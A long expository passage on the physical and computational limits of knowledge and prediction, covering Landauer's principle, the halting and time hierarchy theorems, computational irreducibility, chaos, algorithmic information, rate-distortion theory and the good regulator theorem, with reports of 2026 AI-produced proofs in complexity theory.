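Zurek concludes that "there can be no information without representation". Whatever the demon knows is part of its physical state, and the demon could not act on it otherwise. The same is true of an observer that learns about itself. Recording another of its own bits reduces its missing information but fills one more bit of its memory, so a record of its whole state is subject to the counting limit on self-records.

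### A joint price for measuring and erasing

The work needed to erase a bit depends on the design of the memory, so it isn't always kT ln 2. In *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, Sagawa and Ueda describe a memory made of one molecule in a box divided by a partition. The left compartment stands for 0 and takes up four fifths of the box, while the right stands for 1 and takes up one fifth. Both values are equally likely.

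To erase this memory, an operator first slides the partition to the middle. This compresses the molecule if it is on the left and lets it expand if it is on the right. On average, this step yields 0.22 kT of work. The operator then removes the partition and pushes the molecule into the left four fifths of the box, which takes 0.22 kT of work, so the whole erasure requires no net work on average.

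The expense comes earlier, when the memory records its bit. It starts at 0, so recording a 0 takes no work. Recording a 1 means moving the molecule from the large compartment to the small one, and the compression costs 1.39 kT. The average of the two is 0.69 kT, which is kT ln 2 again. Sagawa and Ueda prove a general bound on the sum:

W(measurement) + W(erasure) ≥ kT × I.

Here I is the mutual information between the memory and the system, which measures how much information the memory holds about the system. It is expressed in nats (1 nat is 1/ln 2 bits), so one bit contributes kT ln 2. A record that is wrong one time in ten contains only 0.53 bits about a fair coin, and the minimum energy required is proportionally lower. The proof covers classical memories, and quantum ones under an additional assumption.

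Either measurement or erasure can be done without work, but not both. However the memory is designed, measuring the gram of water exactly and later erasing the result takes at least 1.2 kilojoules in total. Sagawa and Ueda have also shown that a demon with information I can extract at most kT × I more work than the second law would otherwise allow, so the work needed for measurement and erasure always cancels the gain.

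### Memory that predicts nothing

Most of a full record of the water would soon be useless. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) connects how useless a memory is with how much energy it wastes. In the paper, a changing signal drives a system that is in contact with surroundings at temperature T. The signal might be the concentration of a chemical around a molecule in a living cell. The system's state at any moment depends on the signal, and so contains some memory of it.

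Two quantities describe this memory. I(mem) is the information that the system's present state contains about the present value of the signal, and I(pred) is the information that it contains about the next value. Still and colleagues prove that when the signal changes, the average work lost is

W(lost) = kT × [I(mem) − I(pred)].

"Thermodynamics of Prediction" uses the term "useless nostalgia" for information a system stores about a signal that doesn't help predict its next value. Suppose a sensor copies a signal that is high or low equally often. If each value is independent of the last, the sensor stores one bit about the current value and none about the next, so it wastes kT ln 2 of energy at every step. If the signal stays the same nine times in ten, the sensor's state contains 0.53 bits about the next value, and the waste falls to 0.47 kT ln 2. The result also strengthens Landauer's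 bound, because a system that erases information must give off extra heat for any nostalgia it accumulates along the way.

Still and colleagues conclude that a system with any memory must predict well to waste as little energy as possible. Their proof assumes that the system does not influence the signal it predicts. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) removes this assumption and finds that the conclusion can then fail. When an agent's actions affect what it observes next, predicting well may require remembering past actions, and in some environments the most energy-efficient agents must forget some of them.

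This exception matters for self-knowledge because a part of a system that records the rest will usually also act on it, so the formula of Still and colleagues doesn't apply directly to a brain that monitors itself. It does show that detailed memory can be a burden even when there is room for it. A sensor that followed every collision in its surroundings would mostly store facts that had no bearing on what happened next.

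### Tests in the laboratory

Experimenters can now measure work as small as kT ln 2. In 2010 Shoichi Toyabe and colleagues built a device based on Szilard's engine. *Breaking information-thermodynamics link* (Alicki, 2014) describes how a tiny particle in the device moved at random on an electrically produced "spiral staircase". Whenever a camera showed that the particle had jumped up a step by chance, the apparatus placed a barrier behind it to stop it from falling back. The particle climbed, and its free energy (the energy available for work) increased.

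Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's bound in 2012. Their bit was a microscopic particle that could rest in either of two hollows, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the hollows, pushed the particle into the chosen hollow and raised the barrier again. They used the particle's path to calculate the heat released, which approached the bound when they erased slowly. The erasure succeeded at most 96 per cent of the time. By Shannon's formula, erasure with that success rate removes only 0.76 bits, so it has a lower minimum heat than perfect erasure.

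Alicki objects that neither experiment counted all the work involved. Raising and lowering barriers takes work from outside, and a barrier has to be high enough to keep the particle in place. By Alicki's calculation, at ordinary temperatures, resetting a memory that fails with probability ε takes at least kT ln(1/ε) of work. For a failure rate of 4 per cent, the minimum is 3.2 kT, several times Landauer's figure. A record of the gram of water with only about one wrong bit would need a failure rate of 1 in 4 × 10²³, which raises the minimum to about 54 kT per bit, or roughly 90 kilojoules in all.

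The objection assumes that an operator cannot recover the work of moving a barrier without making the memory less reliable, but Bennett's idealised machines do recover it. Whether or not the objection is right about the ultimate limit, Alicki's figure shows how quickly the work required rises when a record must be both accurate and stable.

Later experiments have come closer to ideal erasure. According to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, one of them erased a bit completely and reached the bound. Another used hollows of unequal shape and erased a bit for less than kT ln 2, as Sagawa and Ueda's off-centre memory would suggest. Other researchers have tested the principle with nanomagnets, superconducting circuits and a single atom.

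The Landauer bound applies to slow erasure, in which the memory can pass heat to its surroundings throughout. Fast erasure leaves too little time for this, so the memory warms up and becomes harder to compress. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) studies the transition between slow and fast erasure in a memory with little friction. The usual bound also assumes that the surroundings are in thermal equilibrium. *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026) concerns surroundings that a demon has biased. To claim a true saving there, one would have to include the energy the demon uses.

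### Whether the argument is circular

Experiments can measure the heat released by an erasure without showing that this heat is why the demon fails. Earman and Norton (1999), in *Exorcist XIV*, argue that information does not explain the failure. The demon is a physical object, so it and the gas form one larger system. If that system obeys the second law, the demon fails for that reason alone, and the heat released in handling information is only a consequence. If it doesn't, a principle about information would need independent support before it could rule out the demon, and they find none in the literature. They write that one early defence of the law is circular because it assumes that the law holds.

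Bennett accepts that this criticism is partly fair. He calls Landauer's principle a restatement of the second law in a sense, but thinks it is useful because it shows where in the cycle the demon must dissipate heat. Distinguished physicists had wrongly thought this happened during measurement. Norton has not changed his mind. In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), he describes the successes of this literature as "merely tendentious relabeling of mundane thermodynamics", and argues that it fails wherever it tries to go further.

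The charge of circularity is fair against Szilard, who assumed the second law and then looked for the entropy increase it required. It is weaker against proofs that start from mechanics. In 2000 Barbara Piechocinska derived Landauer's bound by assuming mainly that the surroundings start in ordinary thermal equilibrium and that the same law of motion applies whichever bit the memory holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is barely any reference to entropy in this proof. But the assumption about equilibrium is hard to justify from mechanics alone. Some physicists also claim that the bound fails at very low temperatures, where the interaction between a memory and its surroundings is no longer negligible.

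Kastner argues that the demon fails because of measurement after all. On this view, chance in thermodynamics reflects real indefiniteness in the particles rather than an observer's ignorance, and the quantum uncertainty principle means that finding out where a molecule is increases entropy. Earman and Norton mention this approach as a persistent minority view and are not satisfied with it. Bennett's reversible measurement challenges any claim that all measurements increase entropy, though it is a theoretical model.

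The dispute over the explanation matters little for what an observer can know, because both sides expect a demon made of ordinary matter to fail. The objection does clarify that the entropy increase comes from resetting physical records, whether or not anyone reads them. The philosopher Karl Popper designed a version of Szilard's engine in which the molecule lifts one of two weights and nobody finds out where the molecule is. The partition's final position still shows which side the molecule was on, and restoring the partition increases the entropy of the surroundings as much as resetting a demon's memory would.

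### Stored bits and the atoms that hold them

A memory card shows how far a real device is from recording its own microstate. A one-terabyte card stores 8 × 10¹² bits and weighs about a quarter of a gram. If it were pure silicon, its entropy at room temperature would be about 1.7 × 10²² bits. The card could therefore hold at most about one two-billionth of a record of its own microstate. Adding more cards wouldn't help, because each would add about two billion times as many unknown bits as it could store.

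The obstacle to a full thermal record is the number of bits and the speed at which they go out of date, not the energy needed to erase them. By Landauer's bound, erasing the entire card could take as little as 23 billionths of a joule, about enough to lift a mosquito by a millimetre. Present-day devices use far more than that, but they still erase terabytes routinely.

Neither prevents us from knowing what the card stores. Landauer distinguished the features of a computer that carry its data, which Bennett calls "information-bearing degrees of freedom", from all the others, such as the vibrations of its atoms. Engineers design the data-carrying features to stay stable despite the motion around them. In the simplest kind of flash memory, for example, a cell holds one digit if its electric charge is above a certain level and the other if it is below. An enormous number of arrangements of atoms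 and electrons therefore count as the same digit.

The atoms in each memory cell are in a different microstate every time a computer reads it, but the stored digit stays the same. A second card can therefore hold an exact copy of all 8 × 10¹² bits.

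## When the rules are known but the behaviour cannot be worked out

An exact copy of a memory card contains every digit stored on it, including any programs. If one of those programs runs without further input, the card's contents determine everything it will do. Even so, there may be no general method for working out what that is, or the calculation may take too long. With physical systems, the future can also depend on digits of the starting state that nobody has measured. There is also no general way to prove that an explanation is the shortest possible.

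### Questions that no single method can answer

The halting problem is to find out whether a given program will ever stop. Running the program gives the answer only if it stops, because a program that has run for a year might stop tomorrow or never. Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can solve this problem in every case.

1. Suppose that a program H takes the text of any program and any input for it, and always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever".
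2. Use H to write another program, C. Given the text of a program p, C runs H to find out what p does when its input is its own text. If H outputs "stops", C goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", C stops.
3. Run C on its own text. If H outputs "stops" for this case, C runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", C stops. H is wrong either way, so there is no such program.

The theorem rules out a single program that is right about all programs, but people can still settle particular cases. One example is a program that goes through the positive whole numbers in turn and adds up the divisors of each number n. It stops if the sum is ever greater than h + eʰ ln h, where h = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.3. The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the program runs forever if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859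 conjecture about prime numbers, is true, and stops if the hypothesis is false. For years nobody knew whether it would stop. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, includes a proof of the hypothesis among that November's results, so the program will never stop.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting theorem to almost every question about what programs do, as opposed to how they are written. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can determine for every program whether it has that property. For example, if a checker could tell whether any given program ever plays song 57, it could be used to find out whether a program p stops. Someone could write a new program that runs p silently and then plays song 57. The new program plays the song only if p stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

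Rice's theorem does not apply to a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and such a checker may still be right about a great many programs. This matters when people cite the theorem against attempts to verify what AI systems will do. Programmers can also write programs whose properties are easy to check. For example, the music player's shuffle program goes through a list of 200 songs, and anyone who reads the code can see that song 57 is on the list.

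### A particle that computes

*Physical unknowables* explains that the halting problem for programs also applies to any physical system in which someone could build a universal computer, because the computer's behaviour is part of the system's behaviour. No general method can therefore predict everything such a system will do, even if the system is deterministic and each step is easy to calculate.

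In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that the system can be as simple as one moving particle. His construction stores a Turing machine's whole tape in the particle's position. In a simplified version, the tape contains only 0s and 1s. The cells from the head rightwards, read as binary digits after the binary point, give a number x between 0 and 1. The cells to the left of the head, read the same way starting with the nearest, give a second number y. The particle's position is the point (x, y) in a square.

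When the head moves one cell to the right, the first digit of x becomes the first digit of y. If x is 0.1011 and y is 0.01, they become 0.011 and 0.101. x doubles and loses its whole part, while y halves and gains 1/2 if the digit was a 1. Geometrically, this stretches the square to twice its width, squashes it to half its height, cuts it in two and stacks the pieces. To include the machine's table of instructions, Moore divided the square into more blocks and moved each block in its own way. He then described how a particle moving in three dimensions, for instance among suitably shaped mirrors, could carry out one such operation each round.

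The particle enters a certain region exactly when the Turing machine stops, so no method can determine, for every starting point, whether the particle will ever enter that region. This is true even if the starting point is known exactly.

The construction needs positions with infinitely many digits. Moving the particle by one billionth of the square's width changes the contents of cells about thirty places from the head. If the square is a metre wide, the thirty-third digit of x corresponds to a distance about the size of an atom. A real particle could serve as a machine with a few dozen cells, but not as one with an endless tape. Wolpert points out in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* that earlier results of this kind all rely on infinities of some sort. According to *Physical unknowables*, Gödel did not believe his incompleteness theorems were relevant to physics.

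An observer can always work out, by counting steps, whether a finite deterministic machine will stop. A machine with 20 bits of memory has 1,048,576 possible states, and if it returns to an earlier state it will repeat the same cycle forever. If it is still running after 1,048,576 steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will never stop.

The number of steps to count doubles with every bit of memory added to the machine. At a billion steps per second, counting them takes about a millisecond for 20 bits, 37 years for 60 bits and 40 trillion years for 100 bits. The counter also needs about as many bits as the machine has, so a machine that uses all its memory for something else cannot keep the count itself. So for real devices, the number of steps matters more than the halting theorem.

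### Steps that nobody can skip

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. For example, a program can answer some yes-or-no questions in about n³ steps, where n is the length of the input, that no program can always answer in n² steps. The proof adds a step limit to the program C. C runs another program on that program's own text for up to that many steps, then outputs the opposite of its answer. Lloyd uses the same construction to argue that there is no faster way to foresee some decisions than to make them.

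The theorem also limits shortcuts. Suppose a method could forecast the state of any program, on any input, after any number of steps t, using only about √t steps of its own. Every question answerable in n³ steps could then be answered in about n^1.5 steps, which is fewer than n² and so contradicts the theorem. Therefore, no general forecasting method can be that much faster than running the program.

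Some programs still have shortcuts. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a million takes a million steps, but the formula t(t + 1)/2, with t equal to a million, gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, at once.

### Computational irreducibility

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find out what it will do with substantially less work than following it step by step. He thinks such processes are common in nature and will prevent anyone, with or without AI, from ever completely solving science.

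Wolfram's favourite examples are elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram ran all of them on a computer in 1981, expecting simple rules to produce simple behaviour. Under rule 30, a cell turns black if its left neighbour is black while the cell and its right neighbour are white, or if its left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two is black. Starting from a single black cell, this rule produces a pattern that looks partly random.

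Wolfram's argument for irreducibility relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence. A natural system's behaviour is the result of a computation, and a scientist predicts it by performing another. According to the principle, the scientist's computation can be at most as sophisticated as the system's, so the scientist cannot count on finding the outcome before the system reaches it.

Matthew Cook proved that the cellular automaton rule 110 is universal, meaning that a suitable starting row makes it imitate any Turing machine. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later showed that it can do so without an exponential slowdown. The time hierarchy theorem then implies that no method can predict rule 110 from every starting row exponentially faster than running it. The principle of computational equivalence is a conjecture, and so is the claim that most complicated-looking processes in nature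 are irreducible. A universal system could still be easy to predict from most of its starting states. Two systems can also be equally sophisticated, in that they can solve the same problems, but need very different numbers of steps.

Wolfram also reports training a neural network to continue the patterns of a cellular automaton. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 adjustable numbers, and it learned from 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide. It continued the simple parts correctly, but in the complicated parts it was often vaguely right and missed the details. Irreducibility would predict this result, but one network's failure cannot show that no shortcut exists.

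Stephen Wolfram accepts that every irreducible process has "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that take limited effort to work out, and thinks that science mostly studies these. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld searched for such aspects systematically. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, reduced each block to a single colour and looked for a rule that gave the blocks' later colours from their current colours alone. They found one for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including Rule 110, so even a universal system can have large-scale features that are easy to predict.

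Rule 146, whose patterns also look disorderly, shows how this works. Under this rule, a cell turns black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. We can divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block dark if all its cells are black and light otherwise. After three steps, a block is dark only if it and both neighbouring blocks were dark before. So a block is dark after 3t steps only if a run of 2t + 1 blocks centred on it was dark at the start. An observer can check this without running the rule.

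However, easy predictions can be uninformative. If the starting colours are random, one block in eight is dark at first, about one in 500 after three steps and one in 33,000 after six. The forecast that nearly every block will be light is correct, but it omits the pattern of black and white cells inside the light blocks. Israeli and Goldenfeld's result shows that an irreducible system can be predictable at some level of detail, but whether that level matters depends on what somebody wants to know.

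### What AI proofs settled in 2026

The halting theorem, Rice's theorem and the time hierarchy theorem are proved outright, but many other claims that a calculation has no shortcut depend on an unproved assumption. AI systems settled several of these claims in the autumn of 2026.

One might ask whether a given 100-bit machine has any starting state from which it will break down within a thousand steps. Anyone can check a suggested state by running the machine, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ states to try. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check in this way, and P is the class of those that are easy to answer. "Easy" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If P and NP turned out to be the same class, the question about the machine would have an efficient general solution.

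The best-known problem in NP is 3-SAT. It asks whether some setting of n switches satisfies a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, by which every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number c above zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the hypothesis is false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, the number of steps in the new method grows roughly as

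2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, but very slowly. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that a similar method by Anthropic is faster than trying every setting only when there are more than 10^10000 switches. Fortnow says that OpenAI's method gives nothing new for many other problems in NP, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many switches. The question about the 100-bit machine runs into the same problem, since the usual translation needs new switches for each of the thousand steps.

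The Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies, also turned out to have an unexpected shortcut. Since the 1960s, the standard method for N measurements had used about N log N operations. Aaronson reports that OpenAI's system proved that about N√(log N) are enough, and that no method of the same kind can do substantially better. So the failure to find a much better method for sixty years was poor evidence that none existed.

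AI systems also proved that some shortcuts don't exist. One of these proofs limits how fast a common method of jumping ahead can be. If each of a system's n quantities tomorrow is a weighted sum of today's n quantities, an n × n table of weights describes the law of motion. Multiplying the table by itself gives the weights for two days, and multiplying the result by itself gives those for four, so twenty multiplications reach day 1,048,576. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations for each multiplication. OpenAI's system proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so the number of operations can fall to roughly n^2.25 for large tables but not below.

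A different proof, by Anthropic's system, concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For the table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables involve more products, and a table with 20 rows and 20 columns involves about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products of 20 numbers each. First-year students learn a method that avoids nearly all this work for the determinant. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the proof that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows. Part of the proof is a diagonal argument.

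This result covers only methods that add and multiply, and general programs can do more. Mathematicians have proved far less about general circuits of logic gates. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that, for problems of this kind, the best known lower limits on the number of gates had grown only in proportion to the size of the input. The first limit to grow faster, for checking whether a list contains duplicates, appeared as an intermediate step in the November proof about multiplying tables.

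Whether P equals NP is still an open question. Fortnow writes that an answer "remains far out of reach for man or machine", whereas Aaronson, writing a day later, expects a proof before long that P and NP differ. Even such a proof would concern the hardest cases of a whole class of problems, so it wouldn't rule out a shortcut for predicting a particular machine or a particular person's next decision.

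### How far ahead a measurement reaches

A forecaster who has the right rule and plenty of computing power can still fail because of a small error in the starting state. In the simplified fish pond, where a density r becomes 4r(1 − r) a week later, starting densities of 0.300 and 0.301 lead to 0.088 and 0.069 after five weeks, and to 0.04 and 0.62 after ten.

In systems like this, a small error grows on average by the same factor in each unit of time. If the error at the start is δ₀, the error after a time t is about

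δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt).

The number λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. A forecast is useful until its error reaches Δ, the largest error that the forecaster will tolerate. Setting δ₀ e^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

For the fish pond λ is ln 2 per week, so errors double every week on average, and the horizon is log₂(Δ/δ₀) weeks. If the forecaster tolerates an error of 0.1 and the initial error is 0.001, the forecast lasts about 6.6 weeks. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends it to 16.6 weeks, and another thousandfold improvement extends it to 26.6.

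Each halving of the initial error takes one more bit of data and extends the forecast by one week. A ten-year forecast would need the starting density to about 523 bits, or 158 decimal places. If the pond holds at most a million fish, a change of one fish shows in the sixth decimal place, so the remaining 152 places correspond to nothing in the pond.

The formula applies only while the error is small, because a density can never be wrong by more than 1. It also requires λ to be positive. A pendulum with friction comes to rest at the same point wherever it starts, so errors in its starting position shrink, and forecasting tomorrow's position needs hardly any data. Growing errors are a problem for weather forecasts but barely affect predictions of next year's eclipses.

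Sensitivity is separate from the cost of calculation, and the fish pond shows this too. If θ is the angle whose sine is √r₀, where r₀ is the starting density, the density after t weeks is

r(t) = sin²(2ᵗθ).

This follows because 4 sin²θ cos²θ equals sin²(2θ), so each week doubles the angle. Anyone can use the formula to jump to week 100 without calculating the 99 weeks before it. But an error in θ also doubles every week, so the answer is meaningless unless θ is accurate to about a hundred bits. If Wolfram is right, Rule 30 has the opposite problem. An observer can copy its starting row exactly, so no error grows, but still has to calculate every step.

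A known law can also stop yielding predictions. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, where a quantity such as the fluid's speed grows without limit. The smooth solution ends there, and better data or more computing power cannot extend it. Real water is made of molecules and would keep moving, so the breakdown is in the equations.

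### Explanations that nobody can prove shortest

The algorithmic information in a description is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No program can calculate this length for every description. Trying every program in order of length does not work, because some will run for a very long time and, by the halting theorem, no general method can tell which of them would eventually stop and output the description.

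In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved a stronger result about what mathematicians can prove. Choose any system of axioms and rules of proof that never leads to a false statement. There is then some number L such that no proof in the system can show, of any particular string of 0s and 1s, that it contains more than L bits of algorithmic information. The argument is short:

1. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order of length. It stops at the first proof that some string contains more than L bits of algorithmic information, and outputs that string.
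2. Suppose that the axioms and the instructions for the search take up 10,000 bits. The program also has to contain the number L. If L is 10,100, this takes 14 bits, so the whole program has 10,014.
3. If such a proof existed, this program of 10,014 bits would output a string that no program of 10,100 bits or fewer can output. That is a contradiction, so there is no such proof.

A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no short description, but nobody can prove from these axioms that the record contains more than 10,100 bits of algorithmic information.

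Proving that a short description exists is much easier, because anyone who finds one can run it and check the output. A person can therefore show that an explanation could be shorter, but generally cannot prove that it is already as short as possible. The same limit applies to a program that contains its own text and tries to find a shorter program that does the same job.

For many practical problems, it is possible to prove that an answer is the best, but the proof takes a lot of computing time. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. In May 2004, other researchers proved that no trip was shorter, using computing time equal to about 85 years on a single machine. Such a proof is possible because there are finitely many trips and the length of each can be calculated. A limit on running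 time also makes the search for short programs finite. Anyone could in principle find the shortest program that outputs a description within a million steps by running every shorter program for that long, but each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to run.

Chaitin's theorem does not rule out understanding a system, because in Wilkenfeld's sense, people understand a system better with any shorter account they can use, even if that account isn't the shortest possible.

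## How models work without completeness

A model is a simplified representation of a system, such as a map, an equation or a program, that people use to answer questions about the system. It can leave out details that don't affect the answers. A typical underground railway map, for example, distorts the distances between stations but shows correctly which lines meet where. Passengers can use it to work out where to change trains, but it could mislead a tourist who wants to know whether two stations are within walking distance.

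Scientists also choose their simplifications to suit the question. An astrophysicist can reasonably treat a star as a perfect sphere when studying how it changes over billions of years. According to American Scientist's *Approximating Reality* (2023), the same assumption is doubtful when studying how sound waves cross the star. Epidemiologists could study the spread of COVID-19 without fully understanding the virus, because their models represented its biology with a single figure, the reproduction number, which is the average number of people each infected person infects.

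### Trading errors for bits

Claude Shannon worked out how much shorter a description can be if its user accepts some errors. In his rate-distortion theory, the distortion D is the average error that the user will tolerate, and the rate R(D) is the smallest number of bits per symbol that keeps the error within D. For a long series of fair coin flips, where D is the share of flips that the description gets wrong,

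R(D) = 1 − h(D), for D between 0 and ½.

Here h(D) is the Shannon entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. A perfect description of fair coin flips takes one bit per flip, but a description with half the flips wrong takes no bits, because writing "heads" every time does equally well. At D = 0.11, h(D) is almost exactly 0.5, so accepting errors in 11 per cent of the flips halves the length of the description. A million flips then fit into about half a million bits, with about 110,000 errors.

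Simple methods do much worse. Someone who keeps every second flip and guesses the rest also stores half a million bits, but gets about 250,000 flips wrong. A better method is to take the flips in threes and store only the majority result, so that "heads, heads, tails" is stored as "heads" and the reader writes down three heads. Of the eight possible triples, two are reproduced exactly and six contain one error. A quarter of the flips are still wrong, but the record takes only a third of a million bits. The formula shows that about 190,000 bits would be enough for this error rate, and methods that work on longer groups can come closer to that limit.

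The limit follows from counting. A series of n flips has 2ⁿ possible outcomes. One stored description can stand for every series that differs from it in at most a share D of places, and there are about 2^(n h(D)) of those. Covering all the outcomes therefore takes at least

2ⁿ / 2^(n h(D)) = 2^(n(1 − h(D)))

descriptions, and it takes n(1 − h(D)) bits to say which of them applies. Shannon proved that descriptions chosen at random do almost this well when n is large.

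The formula depends on what the user counts as an error. Someone who only wants to know how many of the million flips were heads can store the exact number in 20 bits. For physical systems, storing only the quantities the user needs saves more space than tolerating wrong bits. A full record of the gram of water would still take about 2 × 10²³ bits even if it could be 11 per cent wrong, whereas its temperature and pressure, to three digits each, together take about 20.

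### Grouping pasts by their futures

A forecaster can discard any part of a system's history that makes no difference to the forecast. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young defined this idea exactly in 1989, as part of an approach they called computational mechanics. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next.

Suppose an automatic garden sprinkler makes a random choice one morning. With equal odds, it either stays off that day or waters that day and the next, and then it chooses again. A neighbour who can't see the mechanism keeps a diary of wet and dry days, and forecasts the next day by counting the wet days since the last dry one.

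- If the number is even, or zero, the sprinkler is about to choose, and tomorrow will be wet with probability ½.
- If the number is odd, the sprinkler is halfway through a watering, and tomorrow will certainly be wet.

These are the sprinkler's two causal states. There are 3,524,577 possible thirty-day diaries, and all of them except thirty wet days in a row show which state the sprinkler is in. The neighbour can therefore throw the diary away, remember one yes-or-no fact and update it every evening. Looking only at the past week would not be enough, since all seven days might have been wet.

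Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in 2001 that no summary of the past can predict as well as the causal states while storing less information. Even a perfect summary leaves the sprinkler partly unpredictable. The sprinkler makes a fresh choice on two mornings out of three, so an average of 0.67 bits per day cannot be predicted from the past. Many real systems have infinitely many causal states. A forecaster can then merge states whose futures are nearly alike, which saves memory but makes forecasts slightly worse. This is another trade between rate and distortion.

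### Models for control

Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* treats present-day research on complex systems as a revival of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In the 1950s, one of its founders, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, asked how much variety a regulator needs to keep something steady, and answered with the law of requisite variety.

Suppose a greenhouse can lose heat at eight different rates, depending on the weather, and each rate leads to a different temperature at any one heater setting. A heater with only two settings, on and off, can bring at most two of the eight rates to the same temperature, one with each setting, so the greenhouse will have at least four different temperatures. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. The heater therefore needs at least eight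 settings to hold the greenhouse at one temperature in all eight conditions.

The law limits what a regulator can do, but it doesn't specify what information the regulator needs. Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to answer this question in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They consider a system with states s, a regulator with responses r, and a rule that fixes the outcome z for each pair of state and response. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the Shannon entropy of the outcomes. Their theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator responds to each state according to a fixed mapping, r = h(s).

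1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome, z₂.
2. Shift a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the probabilities of z₁ and z₂ more unequal. This lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal.
3. In each state, then, all the responses of an optimal regulator lead to the same outcome. Keep one response for each state and drop the others. The outcomes do not change, and the response now depends only on the state.

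The theorem proves much less than the paper's title suggests. The mapping h may send every state to the same response, so a heater that always stays on would count as a model of the greenhouse if that worked best. The theorem also doesn't require the regulator to contain anything resembling a representation. Conant and Ashby point out that some optimal regulators are not models, though they add that these are all unnecessarily complex. One example is a regulator that chooses at random between two equally good responses. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, because a greenhouse that stays at a constant five degrees below freezing has an entropy of zero.

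*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that covers every successful regulator but uses "model" in a different sense. Regulation succeeds if there is a set of acceptable pairs of regulator and environment states that the two systems never leave once they are in it. An observer can then interpret each regulator state as one in which the regulator "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that occur with it. For example, if a thermostat is "on" only when the room is between 19 and 22 degrees, the observer can read "on" as the belief that the temperature is in that range. Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs change consistently with each new sensor reading, as a reasoner's would, although the reasoner may forget some of what it could have inferred.

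Under this theorem, even a doorstop has a model of its surroundings. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. Their opposite extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They stress that the model depends partly on the observer, who chooses what counts as the agent and what its goal is. The theorem also covers systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady. The model guaranteed by the theorem is still of the environment, so successful self-regulation does not by itself show that a system has a model of itself.

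*The Principle of Incomplete Knowledge* (Heylighen, 1993) argues that any model a control system uses must be simpler than what it models. Otherwise events would take as long in the model as in the world, and the system could anticipate nothing. But an exact copy can also anticipate events if it runs faster than the original, as when the bystander copied D's program onto a faster computer and finished well before D. Heylighen's argument is stronger for a controller that models itself, because it has no faster machine to run the copy on.

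### Useful falsehoods

In a 1966 article on population biology, the biologist Richard Levins argued that a complete model of a living population might need a hundred equations full of quantities that nobody could measure, and that even its solutions would mean nothing to a human reader. Modellers want generality, realism and precision, he wrote, but in practice they have to sacrifice one to get the other two. A detailed model of one species in one fishing ground can be realistic and precise, but it doesn't apply anywhere else. The fish pond rule, 4r(1 − r), is precise and could apply to many species, but it ignores seasons, predators and the age of the fish. A graph showing only that prey become scarcer as predators multiply can be general and realistic, but it provides no numbers.

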